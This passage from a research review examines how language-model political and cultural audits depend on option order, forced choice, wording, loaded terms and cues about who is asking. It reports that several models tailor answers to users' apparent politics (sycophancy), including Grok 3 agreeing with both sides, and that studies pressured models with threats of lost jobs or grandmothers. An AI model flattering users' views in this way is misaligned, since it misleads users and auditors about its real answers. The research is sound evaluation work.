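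*AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026), a benchmark of authoritarian attitudes, also tested newer models. It gave statements from 15 published questionnaires to 17 models from the United States, Europe, Russia and China. In one part the models chose from a fixed list of answers, and in another they wrote open responses that other language models rated. The main result was the share of answers that agreed with an authoritarian position.

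Einwiller and colleagues repeated the test with the options reversed and concluded that option order did not significantly affect their results. For the fixed answers, the models' average results in the two orders correlated at 0.93, so the models kept nearly the same ranking. The correlation for the open responses was 0.73. Reversing the options raised the average score by 0.03 for fixed answers and lowered it by 0.03 for open ones, and neither change was clearly different from zero.

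This is good evidence that the benchmark's averages are stable, but individual answers could still have changed. Some of the statements express authoritarian views and others oppose them. If a model moves towards "agree" after the reversal, its score rises on the authoritarian statements and falls on the others, so the average may barely change. In an audit whose questions are all worded in one direction, the same shift would change the average. The lower correlation for open responses may also be partly due to errors by the rating models, which detected only 38 percent of the authoritarian responses in a check against human ratings.

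Choosing at random among the fixed options would give an authoritarian answer 44.7 percent of the time, while several models gave one between 18 and 34 percent of the time. Many of today's tuned models therefore seem to respond to the content of survey questions. But a model can also get a low rate by repeatedly choosing a neutral midpoint, which raised some models' scores in the European audit.

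### Whether models share people's response biases

People are also sensitive to the order of survey options. They tend to favour options near the top when they read a list, and often favour the last ones when an interviewer reads the options aloud. If models had the same biases, option order would be less of a problem because it would affect model and human answers in the same way.

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested this with nine models: three base versions of Llama 2, three chat versions, Solar (a tuned version of Llama 2) and two versions of GPT-3.5. They changed questions from the American Trends Panel in ways known to affect people's answers, and collected 50 answers from each model to both versions of every question. The table shows how many models' answers changed significantly in the direction they count as human-like.

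| Change to the question | Usual effect on people | Same direction | Opposite direction | No significant change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest an answer ("Wouldn't you agree…?") | More people agree | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Reverse the options | People favour those at the top | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Remove the middle option | People move to the mild options on either side | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Add "don't know" | Fewer people choose the middle option | 5 | 1 | 3 |
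| Ask about forbidding instead of allowing | Fewer people choose to forbid | 1 | 3 | 5 |

No model behaved like people on all five changes. On option order, the three base models shifted in one direction and four of the six tuned models shifted in the other. The study classes the base models' shift as the human one, but its formula and its description of how it relabelled the reversed answers leave some doubt about which way each group shifted. It is therefore safer to conclude only that base and tuned models reacted differently.

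The result for "forbid" is also weak, because it is based on only 40 pairs of questions and some of the rewritten questions changed more than the verb. One original question was about advertisers using facial recognition to see how people respond to displays, while its rewritten version was about companies using it to track employees' attendance. A difference between the answers could come from the change of subject.

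Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier later found in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* that models clearly favoured the last option whatever it meant, according to the summary by Einwiller and colleagues. Together with the A-bias in earlier models, this suggests that auditors cannot correct scores by subtracting a fixed amount for the first or last option, and have to vary the order for each model they test. *QSTN* (2025) describes software that can automatically randomise or reverse the options and change their labels from letters to numbers.

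*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that changing questions to a yes-or-no format also significantly altered models' answers across the tasks, models and languages it tested. Survey designers often avoid this format because people tend to agree with whatever the question suggests.

Tjuatja and colleagues also changed the questions in ways that earlier research had found not to affect people, such as adding typing errors or scrambling the letters inside words. All nine models changed their answers significantly in at least some of these tests. Where both a base model and its chat version reacted, the chat version usually changed more, and its changes were 81 percent larger on average. The chat models were less sensitive than base models to most of the changes that do affect people. Further training therefore did not make them more reliable respondents in general.

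People are usually less affected by such changes when they are confident in their opinions. The researchers checked whether the same was true of models by comparing the entropy of each model's original answers with the size of its shifts. They found no relationship between the two in seven of the nine models. A model that gives the same answer nearly every time may still switch when the question changes, so repeating the same prompt is not enough to show that an answer is stable.

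A high alignment score also did not guarantee human-like behaviour. The two GPT-3.5 models had nearly identical representativeness scores on the original questions, but their answers changed very differently when the questions were altered. For example, adding a "don't know" option shifted GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers by about 12 points in the opposite direction to people's, while GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct's answers hardly changed.

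## Forced choices, rewording and presentation

Auditors also have to decide whether a model may decline to choose. The Political Compass Test forces a choice, because it offers four answers to each of its 62 statements and none is neutral. The statements cover the economy, religion, sex, personal values, society and the respondent's country. They include "the freer the market, the freer the people" and "all authority should be questioned".

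Chatbots often respond to such statements by laying out both sides, so researchers who want a score have to push them to choose. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, tested how much this pushing affects the result. They found 12 earlier studies that had given the Political Compass Test to language models. Ten of these used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four answers, and only three had checked whether the results survived any other change to the prompt. The percentages Röttger and colleagues reported are now mainly of historical interest because they come from ten models tested in January 2024, but later researchers have reused the design and prompts.

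### When models may decline

In the first experiment, the prompt asked for the model's opinion of each statement and listed the four options, but did not require the model to choose one. Zephyr, an open model, and three of the four GPT versions gave no usable answer to any of the 62 statements. The fourth, a version of GPT-3.5, gave one usable answer. The Llama 2 chat models gave usable answers to between 6.5 and 45.2 percent of the statements. Two versions of Mistral 7B had the highest rates, at 75.8 and 71.0 percent.

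Few of the other replies were flat refusals. The researchers read 100 of them and found that in 95 the model stated that it could not express an opinion. But 63 of the 100 gave arguments for both sides, 22 argued for one side, and only 6 refused to answer at all. A person could also reasonably take a neutral position on many of the statements, but the test did not allow one.

Röttger and colleagues then added one of four demands. The mildest was "Only answer with the label", and the second told the model that it had to pick an option. The third added that the user would otherwise lose their job, and the fourth that they would lose their job and their grandmother. The two GPT-4 versions still gave few or no usable answers. GPT-3.5 mostly complied with every demand, and one Mistral version always did. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped complying when the prompt mentioned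 terrible consequences.

The wording of the demand therefore affects which models get a score and which models researchers study. For their next experiments, Röttger and colleagues kept the two models that had complied most, which left out GPT-4.

Some earlier researchers had defended forced choice as a way to reveal biases that a model's usual caution conceals. Röttger and colleagues object that if a model takes no side by default, the side it picks under pressure is poor evidence of its values. Both positions have some merit, because a forced choice fairly tests what a model tells users who demand a one-word answer, but not what it tells everyone else.

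### Ten ways to ask for an opinion

The next experiment changed only the question before each statement. The researchers wrote ten versions with nearly the same meaning. One was "What is your opinion on the following proposition", and another replaced "opinion" with "view". For each model, the table shows the two wordings that produced the furthest apart scores. Negative scores are left on the economic axis and libertarian on the social axis.

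| Model | Wording | Economic | Social |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Asks for the model's "perspective" | −3.6 | −5.2 |
| Mistral 7B | Asks how the model "perceives" the statement | −6.0 | −3.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | Asks how the model "perceives" the statement | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | Tells the model to "state" its opinion | −3.2 | −4.4 |

For both models, the two positions are about 3 units apart on a map 20 units wide. This is more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test website's map before the 2020 election, though the website placed the candidates closer together than most Americans probably would have.

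Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under all ten wordings, but the strength of their lean varied with the wording. Two studies using different wordings could have disagreed about which model was more libertarian.

The quadrant stayed stable even though some answers to individual statements changed with the wording of the prompt. GPT-3.5 agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". It contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral did so on 14. Each model stayed on the same side of the remaining statements under every wording.

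### Essays instead of options

In their last experiment, Röttger and colleagues removed the four options and asked the model for a piece of writing, such as a blog post or an opinion piece, giving its opinion of the statement. The prompt still required a clear stance for or against. GPT-4 classified the results and matched human labels almost perfectly on a sample of 200.

On about one statement in three (19 for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral), the model agreed under most of the multiple-choice wordings but disagreed in most of the essays. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any statement.

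The researchers report that the essays were generally more right-leaning on economics and more libertarian on social questions. The evidence for the economic shift is thin because it rests on few statements. Of the changes that affected the economic score, 4 of 6 for GPT-3.5 and 7 of 10 for Mistral went from left to right. The evidence for the social shift is stronger, with 11 of 13 changes for GPT-3.5 and 9 of 13 for Mistral going in the libertarian direction.

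Even so, both shifts may come partly from the format. Every change was from agreement to disagreement, and Röttger and colleagues mention that the models may generally tend to disagree in the essays. In the sample that people labelled, 79 percent of the responses disagreed with the statement. If that tendency changed the answers, the direction of each shift depends on which statements the models had agreed with in multiple choice, and doesn't show that they lean differently politically in essays.

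The models' positions still changed with the wording of the prompt when they wrote essays. Across ten essay prompts, GPT-3.5 took both sides on 13 statements and Mistral on 10. Röttger and colleagues conclude that researchers should make "local" claims about a model's opinions, limited to the setting they tested, and should choose settings that resemble real use.

### Format changes and differences between countries

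It is unclear whether three units on the compass is a lot. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, used a more informative benchmark, the differences between countries. They took 180 four-option questions that pollsters had asked in 15 countries and converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1. The standard deviation between countries was 0.114.

They then put the questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, and made two changes that kept the meaning the same. One reversed the direction of the options, so that 1 meant "not at all important" instead of "very important". The other asked for the number of the chosen option instead of its text. Both changes affected the answers of all five models, and the average shift was often larger than 0.114. Neighbouring answers on a four-option scale are 0.33 apart, so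 a model that moved one step in the same direction on about a third of the questions would have an average shift of about that size.

A shift of this size does not necessarily change which countries a model resembles most. When Liu, Kaneko and Chu shuffled the answer options, the models' country scores hardly changed. The models in that study wrote a percentage for every option, while Khan and colleagues recorded single answers at a temperature of 0. With single answers, a tiny change in the probabilities can change a model's answer from one option to the next. A shift towards the same end of every scale may also move a model away from many countries at once.

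The researchers also tested values indirectly, through hiring decisions. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters into pairs with opposite cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the five models rated them. There were 100 pairs for each of six cultural dimensions. Asking for two or three sentences of reasoning before the rating shifted the models' preference by 0.77, on a scale from −1 to 1, for long-term versus short-term orientation, but by only 0.015 for attitudes to hierarchy. Changing the number of rating points between four, five and six had effects of at most 0.088, although the study measured these with a slightly different formula.

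The reasoning result is the most relevant to current audits, because many recent models reason before they answer. Changing the model's role is a less convincing test of stability. The researchers told the model that it was a hiring manager, a career coach or a job applicant, and treated these roles as interchangeable, but a manager and an applicant could sensibly look for different things in a letter.

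### Whether agreement on some issues predicts agreement on others

Auditors often draw general conclusions from a limited set of questions. To test whether such conclusions are reliable, Khan and colleagues had the five models answer a 24-question survey of cultural values as typical people from 65 countries. They grouped the countries by similarity on all six of the survey's dimensions, then regrouped them using fewer. With only one or two dimensions, the new groups matched the original ones about as well as random groups would. With most of the dimensions, the match exceeded 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

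Human answers gave much the same result. A country's score on one dimension of culture is a poor guide to its scores on the others, whether people or models fill in the survey. This is a good reason not to generalise from a narrow audit, but it isn't evidence that models are less coherent than people. The test is also indirect, because it measures how countries group together rather than how well a model agrees with any of them. Each country was assigned to only one model, so differences between models could affect the groups.

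In a further test, the models answered the 180 questions as people from each of the 15 countries. On average, their answers were 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries were from one another. With a prompt that software had optimised using real answers, the figure was 1.94. Part of this gap may come from the method of comparison. The dataset records how each country's respondents divided, so the calculation presumably represents each country by an average, somewhere in the middle of the scale, while a model's single answer has to be one of four points. Averages tend to lie closer to one another than to single answers, even those from real people.

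### How models value lives in different countries

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) also used forced choice, and reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives from the United States for one from Japan. The researchers described two outcomes, asked the model which "implied state of the world" it would prefer, and told it to respond with only "A" or "B". For most experiments, they collected ten answers with the outcomes in each order and combined them.

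From many such pairs, they estimated how much the model values each outcome. Their method assumes that the value of an outcome varies randomly around an average $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2$. The probability that the model prefers $x$ to $y$ is then

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ converts the gap into a probability, which is 50 percent when the averages are equal. To get exchange rates, the researchers varied the number of lives $N$ and fitted a curve for each country $X$:

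$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

Ten American lives are worth one Japanese life if the two curves give them the same value. Because of the logarithm, the rate is much more sensitive than the ranking. If both curves have the same slope, halving the gap between them leaves the ranking unchanged but lowers the exchange rate from 10 to about 3.2 (the square root of 10).

Khan and colleagues suspected that the finding depended on the lack of a neutral option. They asked GPT-4o to compare saving one person from one country with saving one person from another, using the same 11 countries. With four possible answers, from "strongly prefer Option A" to "strongly prefer Option B", GPT-4o favoured some countries over others. When they added "No preference" in the middle, GPT-4o chose it in 100 percent of comparisons, so every country scored 0.50.

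This result shows that GPT-4o does not always rank people by nationality when asked to compare them. An audit that reported only the four-option version would be badly incomplete. But Mazeika and colleagues' original claim was narrower. They wrote that the bias appears only in the pattern of the model's forced choices, and that the model might deny any such preference if asked outright. The rerun supports them on this point, because the four-option version also produced unequal values, even though the researchers had compared every pair in both orders.

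The rerun also leaves the exchange rate untested. It always compared one life with one life, and Khan and colleagues note that they did not use the original method of calculating rates. A model that values all lives equally, but breaks ties in favour of poorer countries when it has to choose, would look biased in one-to-one comparisons. It should still prefer saving ten people to saving one, whereas a rate of ten to one implies that the model often favoured the smaller number. Testing whether it would still do so without a forced choice would require offering "No preference" in comparisons of unequal numbers.

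The original study allowed for one kind of indifference. Given a choice between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o picked "A" in both orders. It always picked the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues infer that the model expresses indifference by always picking "A", which becomes a 50–50 split when the two orders are combined. They found that combining the orders made the models' choices much easier to predict. However, the method cannot detect indifference if a model breaks ties by consistently favoring the same outcome, because that looks the same as a preference.

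"Willing to trade" may also overstate what these answers show. The prompt describes the two options as observations about the state of the world, without stating that choosing one group means letting the other die. A model could prefer one piece of news over the other without being prepared to sacrifice anyone.

Mazeika and colleagues kept the finding in a later conference version but moved it to an appendix. They also added a comparison with a model that answers at random. Their method predicted 92.0 percent of GPT-4o's preferences on new pairs of outcomes, but only 50.3 percent of the random model's. GPT-4o's forced choices are therefore far from random in general, but the comparison doesn't test whether it would make them if it could decline.

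Their checks on prompt wording support the same conclusion. The values they estimated for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini correlated highly across seven languages, different option labels, typing errors and several phrasings of the question. But such correlations can stay high as long as the broad order holds, such as a saved child ranking far above a coffee mug. Small changes among outcomes of similar value would barely affect the correlations but could greatly alter an exchange rate.

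Even the order in which models rank countries may not be fixed. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that it shifts with the deployment context (the setting in which someone uses the model). Such rankings remain popular, though. The Center for AI Safety, where several of the original researchers work, now publishes how models value countries, politicians, companies and Pokémon in Phan, Mazeika and colleagues' *AI Values Dashboard* (2026).

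### Which changes matter most

Models can also change their answers to factual questions when the prompt changes, so some of this instability may have nothing to do with opinions. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) compared three sets of factual multiple-choice questions with three sets of questions about beliefs, including the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey. They tested models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. For each question, they measured consistency as the share of prompt versions that produced the model's most common answer.

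| Change to the prompt | Factual questions | Belief questions |
|---|---|---|
| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Logically equivalent instructions | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Different option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Different layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Different option order | 0.485 | 0.328 |

Averaged over all seven changes, consistency was 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for belief questions. The figures for option order need some caution, because a model that usually answers correctly should do so in any order, and 0.485 on factual questions is surprisingly low. The study explains how it matched substituted labels to the original answers but is less clear about how it matched reordered options. Without the option-order figures, the averages are 0.91 and 0.86. Belief questions are still less stable, but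 most of their instability also occurs with factual questions.

A consistency of 0.888 for paraphrases is compatible with the many contradictions that Röttger and colleagues found. If a model answers two thirds of the questions identically under all ten wordings and splits seven to three on the rest, its average consistency is 0.9, yet it has contradicted itself on a third of the questions. A single prompt would give a fair idea of that model's average lean but could easily mislead about any one issue.

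In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) gave the test to four small open models, using the ten wordings from the 2024 study and varying temperature and other settings that control how a model selects its words. The settings had almost no significant effect on the scores. The wording strongly affected economic scores, but its effect on social scores was less consistent across models. On a similar quiz called 8 Values, the wording significantly affected every score for every model.

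The researchers also trained each model further on eight datasets, four of which contained political text. Training usually shifted a model's compass scores, and the nonpolitical text did so about as often as the political text. For Mistral, every dataset produced a significant shift on both axes.

One possible explanation is that any further training changes how a model handles the quiz format. Another is that ordinary text carries political associations. In an experiment by Graham and colleagues, for example, answers that favoured country music moved GPT-4.1 closer to Republicans. The quiz study cannot distinguish between these explanations because it counted how often scores changed significantly but did not compare the directions of change. It also used nearly 2,700 sets of quiz results, enough for quite small shifts to be statistically significant.

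### Politically loaded words

The rewordings so far were supposed to be neutral. Real users often choose words that reveal a side, such as "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such terms on ten models, using pairs of questions on ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. The two questions in each pair asked about the same policy, one in each side's vocabulary. The models answered both on a five-point scale and in free text, which other language models rated on the same scale.

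Every model's answers moved towards the side whose vocabulary the question used. The gap between the two versions averaged 0.74 points across all ten models and both formats. The effect was largest for questions on Gaza and gun control, at over a point, and smallest for immigration, at 0.28.

The average can shift because a model agrees less strongly, without changing sides, so the researchers also counted reversals, where a model supported one side in one version and the opposite side in the other. In multiple choice, these occurred in 24.0 percent of pairs for the seven open-weight models and 7.3 percent for the three closed ones. In free text, the rates were 9.8 and 1.2 percent. Nearly all of the closed models' multiple-choice reversals came from GPT-6 Luna, which reversed in 20.9 percent of pairs. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each reversed in at most 0.9 percent.

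Loaded terms affected how firmly those two models took a side, but almost never which side they took. For GPT-6 Luna and many of the open models, an auditor's choice of words could determine the answer on a sizeable minority of questions. The free-text figures are less certain, because the open models' combined reversal rate ranged from 7.8 to 20.5 percent depending on which model rated the responses.

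Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also tested questions with a built-in assumption, such as that immigration strains public services or that it helps the economy. These had a larger average effect of 1.14 points. But in the multiple-choice version, the models rated separate statements from each side, and the researchers reversed the scores for one side, so a model that agreed with every statement would appear to swing from one side to the other. Some of the multiple-choice effect could therefore come from a general tendency to agree. Most models showed an even larger effect on the free-text questions, which did not ask for agreement with a statement, though a model may have just accepted the claim it was given.

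Averaging the results from both versions does not remove these effects, though it can remove the effect of option order. Wording that favoured one side moved the models an average of 0.74 points from their answers to neutral questions from national election surveys, while wording that favoured the other side moved them only 0.23 points in the opposite direction, so the average of the two would be about a quarter of a point from the neutral result. Loaded words also affect people's answers, but the study did not put its reworded questions to people, so it can't show whether models are more suggestible than voters.

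### A reversed political division

Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, used data on how 1,991 adults in Chile, 843 in France and 434 in Brazil chose between pairs of policy proposals. They gave models a description of each person and had them choose between the same pairs. Some versions of the description included the person's left-right position as a bare number. Swapping the two proposals' places in the prompt changed between 12.3 and 31.2 percent of the models' choices.

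For one model, Qwen3-32B, the researchers labelled the ends of the left-right scale "extreme left" and "extreme right" in the local language. This changed 28.1 percent of its choices in Chile, 22.4 percent in Brazil and 20.5 percent in France. To see whether the changes were improvements, they calculated how strongly each proposal divided left from right among the real people and among the simulated ones, and correlated the two sets of results. In Chile, the correlation rose from −0.44 to +0.41. Without the labels, the model had tended to give the left's proposals to the right and vice versa.

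The labels brought the political division closer to the human one in all three countries, but the model matched individual people's choices only 3 to 4 percentage points more often. Its simulated people also remained far too alike. Across the study's main comparisons, the variation among them was 0.4 to 10.5 percent of that among real people, and in Chile the labels reduced it further. Two auditors using this model could have reported opposite political divisions in Chile because of a few words in the prompt, but both would have found too little variation.

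## How answers change with who seems to be asking

Survey respondents sometimes adjust their answers to the person asking, which is called the interviewer effect. Language models similarly adapt their answers to the user's apparent views, a tendency called sycophancy. Training on human ratings probably encourages this, since raters tend to prefer responses that match their views.

A default prompt doesn't describe the asker, but a model might still answer as if a particular kind of person had written it. An audit's score would then combine the model's own lean with an adjustment to that imagined person. Petter Törnberg and Michelle Schimmel argue in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) that this happens in standard political audits.

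### One sentence about the asker

In April 2026, Törnberg and Schimmel gave GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1 the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, 25 questions from a Pew quiz that sorts Americans into political types, and 1,540 questions from the American Trends Panel. The models first answered everything with the default prompt. They then repeated the Political Compass Test, the Pew quiz and the 500 panel questions that most divide Democrats from Republicans, with various sentences about the asker added to the prompt. The study requested 30,990 responses in all.

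With the default prompt, all six models leaned left on all three questionnaires. Their answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 57 to 63 percent of the 1,540 panel questions, and on 70 to 77 percent of the 500 most divisive ones. These percentages ignore how much closer the answers were, and a model with no lean would score about 50 percent.

The Political Compass result is less secure than the other two. The researchers classed 36 of its statements as right-wing and 20 as left-wing, so under their scoring a model that agreed with everything would look slightly right-wing. They conclude that a tendency to agree can't explain the left lean. But Debevc and colleagues reconstructed the website's own scoring rule, and under that rule always agreeing gives a libertarian score. The results from the panel questions don't have this problem, because they compare the model's answers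 with people's actual answers.

The next table shows how the 500 panel questions came out when one sentence about the asker preceded each question.

| What the added sentence stated | Questions on which the models were closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Nothing (default prompt) | 70–77% |
| The asker is a university researcher auditing AI | Within 5 points of the default |
| The asker is a progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
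| The asker is a conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The Republican version read "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." It lowered the share of answers closer to Democrats' views by between 28 and 62 percentage points, depending on the model. On the Political Compass Test, scored here from −2 (left) to 2 (right), five of the six models moved from the left half of the scale to the right half. GPT-5 went from −1.07 to +0.47. The sixth model, GPT-4o, moved from −1.12 to −0.50 but stayed on the left.

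The matching sentence about a progressive Democrat raised the share by only 10 to 17 points. The asymmetry is larger when measured by Wasserstein distance. The Republican sentence moved the models an average of 0.081 closer to Republicans, while the Democratic sentence moved them 0.010 closer to Democrats, about an eighth as much. The asymmetry appeared in every model when the researchers collected three more answers to each question, and again when they set the temperature to 0, so chance variation between answers doesn't explain it.

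### Whether the asymmetry is a ceiling effect

The models may have moved less to the left because their answers already leaned that way. Suppose 80 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans support a policy, and a model answers "support". Its distance is 0.2 from Democrats and 0.6 from Republicans. No single answer is closer to Democrats, so a progressive asker can't reduce that distance, but a conservative asker who gets the model to answer "oppose" reduces its distance from Republicans to 0.4. A model equally inclined to tailor its answers to either asker would therefore appear to do so only for conservatives.

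Törnberg and Schimmel reply that the raw percentages also show the asymmetry. But percentages also have a ceiling. If a model is already closer to Democrats on about 74 percent of the questions, a progressive asker can change only the remaining 26 percent. As shares of the largest possible change, the two effects were similar, at about half for the progressive sentence and three fifths for the conservative one, using the midpoints of the reported ranges.

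The researchers treat a ceiling as a natural explanation and use it to argue against the idea that models resist conservative users. They found that the models furthest to the left by default moved furthest to the right for a Republican asker (a correlation of 0.80 across the six models) and moved least for a progressive one. This is evidence against resistance, but it does little to explain why the models moved. If the Republican sentence took every model to the same final position, those that started furthest left would move furthest, whatever the cause.

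*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) provides a fairer test, with room to move in either direction from the starting point. Scripted users talked to six AI systems about abortion, revealing their own views over several messages, and then asked whether abortion should be legal. Two language models scored each answer from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). GPT-5.5 averaged 6.79 when the user had revealed nothing, 8.40 with strongly liberal users and 4.82 with strongly conservative ones. It moved 1.6 points towards the liberal users and 2.0 towards the conservative ones, far from a ratio of eight to one. The topic and method differ from those of the questionnaire study, but the result fits the ceiling explanation well.

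### Whether the sentence invites role-play

The prompt "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" describes the asker, but its first four words resemble an instruction to answer as a conservative Republican, a type of prompt that the next section covers. If models interpret it that way, their answers are evidence of instruction-following rather than sycophancy.

Törnberg and Schimmel concede that instruction-following almost certainly contributes, but they doubt it is the whole explanation. One of their reasons is the correlation of 0.80, since they would expect a model with firm left-wing commitments to resist such an instruction. This is unconvincing, because a model that simply played a Republican would give Republican answers whatever its default answers were, which would produce the same correlation.

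The other sentences are better evidence. One described the asker as a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, who was studying policy attitudes. It doesn't begin with "As a", and a model has no obvious reason to read it as an instruction to play a role. It still shifted the models' answers to the right, though by less. A similar sentence about the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, had little effect.

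Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, separated the user from the role more carefully. They asked 13 models to comment on 450 short news items about policy, each with evidence for both sides. In one version, they told the model that the analysis was for a user from one of nine groups in Pew's typology of American voters, such as "Faith and Flag Conservatives". The user expressed no opinion. Three language models, two of them among the 13 tested, scored each response from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

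All 13 models shifted towards the position they associated with the user's group. The two most responsive, Kimi-K2.5 and GLM-4.7, moved by up to 9 points for right-leaning groups and up to 7 for left-leaning ones. The leftmost and rightmost shifts were 4.0 points apart for Mistral Small 3.2 and 4.6 points apart for Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers also assigned political roles to five of the models and then varied the user. The assigned role changed a model's baseline answers, but it accounted for at most 1.3 percent of the variation in how far the user's details moved them, so playing a role and adapting to a user seem to be largely separate effects. However, a prompt asking for an analysis "for a user" with a particular background may itself encourage the model to tailor its answer. The scores are also rough, since the judging models' ratings correlated at only 0.63 with human ratings in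 a check of 100 responses.

When the user instead gave an opinion and no group label, the ranking of the models by how much their answers shifted nearly reversed. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the two models least affected by labels, was the most affected by opinions. Kimi-K2.5's answers moved away from the opinions users expressed. An audit that tests only one kind of cue could therefore rate a highly sycophantic model as steady.

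### Whether the default answer is itself an accommodation

A model that changes its answers when the user identifies as Republican wasn't necessarily adapting to a presumed asker when the user was unidentified. Suppose one model leans left and infers nothing about who is asking, but adjusts when told. Another has no lean, but treats anyone asking survey questions as a liberal researcher and adjusts its answers to suit that person. Both could give identical answers with the default prompt and with every cue, so the experiment described so far can't tell them apart.

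Törnberg and Schimmel tried to distinguish these cases using the 30 most divisive panel questions. For each question, the models first had to name the answer that "the person asking this question wants to hear" and then give their own. The researchers defined the Democratic answer as the option with the largest lead among Democrats over Republicans.

With the default prompt, which did not identify the asker, the models said the asker wanted the Democratic answer 75 percent of the time and the Republican answer 11 percent of the time. The rate for the Democratic answer was similar, at 87 percent, when the asker was a progressive Democrat, but only 19 percent when the asker was a conservative Republican.

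Another possible explanation for the 75 percent is that a model predicts the asker wants to hear whichever answer it treats as correct, just as people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them. The model's lean would then produce its guess about the asker, not the reverse. Requesting both answers in one reply makes this harder to rule out, because a model may keep them consistent. The researchers also warn that a model's account of its reasoning can differ from the computation that produced its answer.

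In a second probe, models described the likely asker. Of 353 descriptions, 94 percent mentioned a researcher, pollster, academic or survey analyst, and most cited the multiple-choice format as the clue. On a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), the models placed this person at 3.9 on average, close to the midpoint of 4, which fits poorly with the idea that they were adjusting their answers to suit a liberal asker.

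The most direct test replaced the imagined researcher with a student doing civics homework, an "ordinary American" answering a survey, or a retiree filling in a survey from the mail. If the default lean came mainly from assuming that a liberal academic was asking, it should have shrunk a lot for the retiree. The table shows how the models' average distance from Democrats changed on the 30 questions.

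| Asker | Change in distance from Democrats |
|---|---|
| Student | −0.008 |
| Retiree | +0.032 |
| Ordinary American | +0.035 |
| Progressive Democrat | −0.067 |
| Conservative Republican | +0.469 |

An asker presented as an ordinary American shifted the models' answers about 7 percent as far as one presented as a conservative Republican. The effect was larger for GPT-5, whose distance from Democrats rose from 0.172 to 0.315, so some of its default lean may depend on an implicit assumption about who is asking. For the group as a whole, these results suggest that tailoring answers to the asker explains only a small part of the lean. They aren't conclusive, since a model may also associate students and retirees with particular views.

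Törnberg and Schimmel accept that all six models lean left, in the sense that they answer more like Democrats under the prompts auditors normally use. They doubt that anyone can write a neutral prompt, because every prompt suggests some kind of asker, and they don't claim that the lean would vanish under one. Their experiment shows that a default score is a poor guide to the answers a self-declared conservative would get. Their claim that standard audits "partly" capture sycophancy is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show how large that part is.

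### When users reveal their views in conversation

Few people tell a chatbot which party they support. In Timoneda's experiment, users instead revealed their views in small talk. They first explained why the topic was on their mind, then stated opinions and reacted to the system's replies. After asking the test question, they pressed twice for a direct answer. The study covers 7,500 conversations with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, Gemma 4, Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

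The study counts refusals to take a position as results, while most audits leave them out. On abortion, GPT-5.5 declined to take a position in 7 percent of its answers, and the other five systems declined in 76 to 100 percent. Claude took a position in 35 percent of its answers to strongly conservative users and in about 3 percent to everyone else. Scoring refusals as neutral would put Claude near the centre and hide the difference in how it treated users.

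Two versions of Grok show the same problem. With refusals scored at the midpoint of 5, Grok 3 averaged 5.10 on abortion and Grok 4.3 averaged 4.72. But when Grok 3 took a position, it agreed with users on both sides, averaging 9.2 with strongly liberal users and 1.9 with moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3's answers scored between 3.9 and 4.7 with strongly liberal users and averaged 0.83 with strongly conservative ones. These scores by user group come from the minority of conversations in which Grok answered, so they are less certain than those for GPT-5.5.

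The effect of the user's views also depended on the topic. All six systems adapted to users' opinions of pineapple on pizza, which Timoneda included as a topic with nothing at stake. On climate change, four of the systems gave sceptics and non-sceptics almost the same answer. Gemma often declined to answer sceptics, and Grok played down the problem's severity for them. No system softened its condemnation of Nazism for users who sympathised with it.

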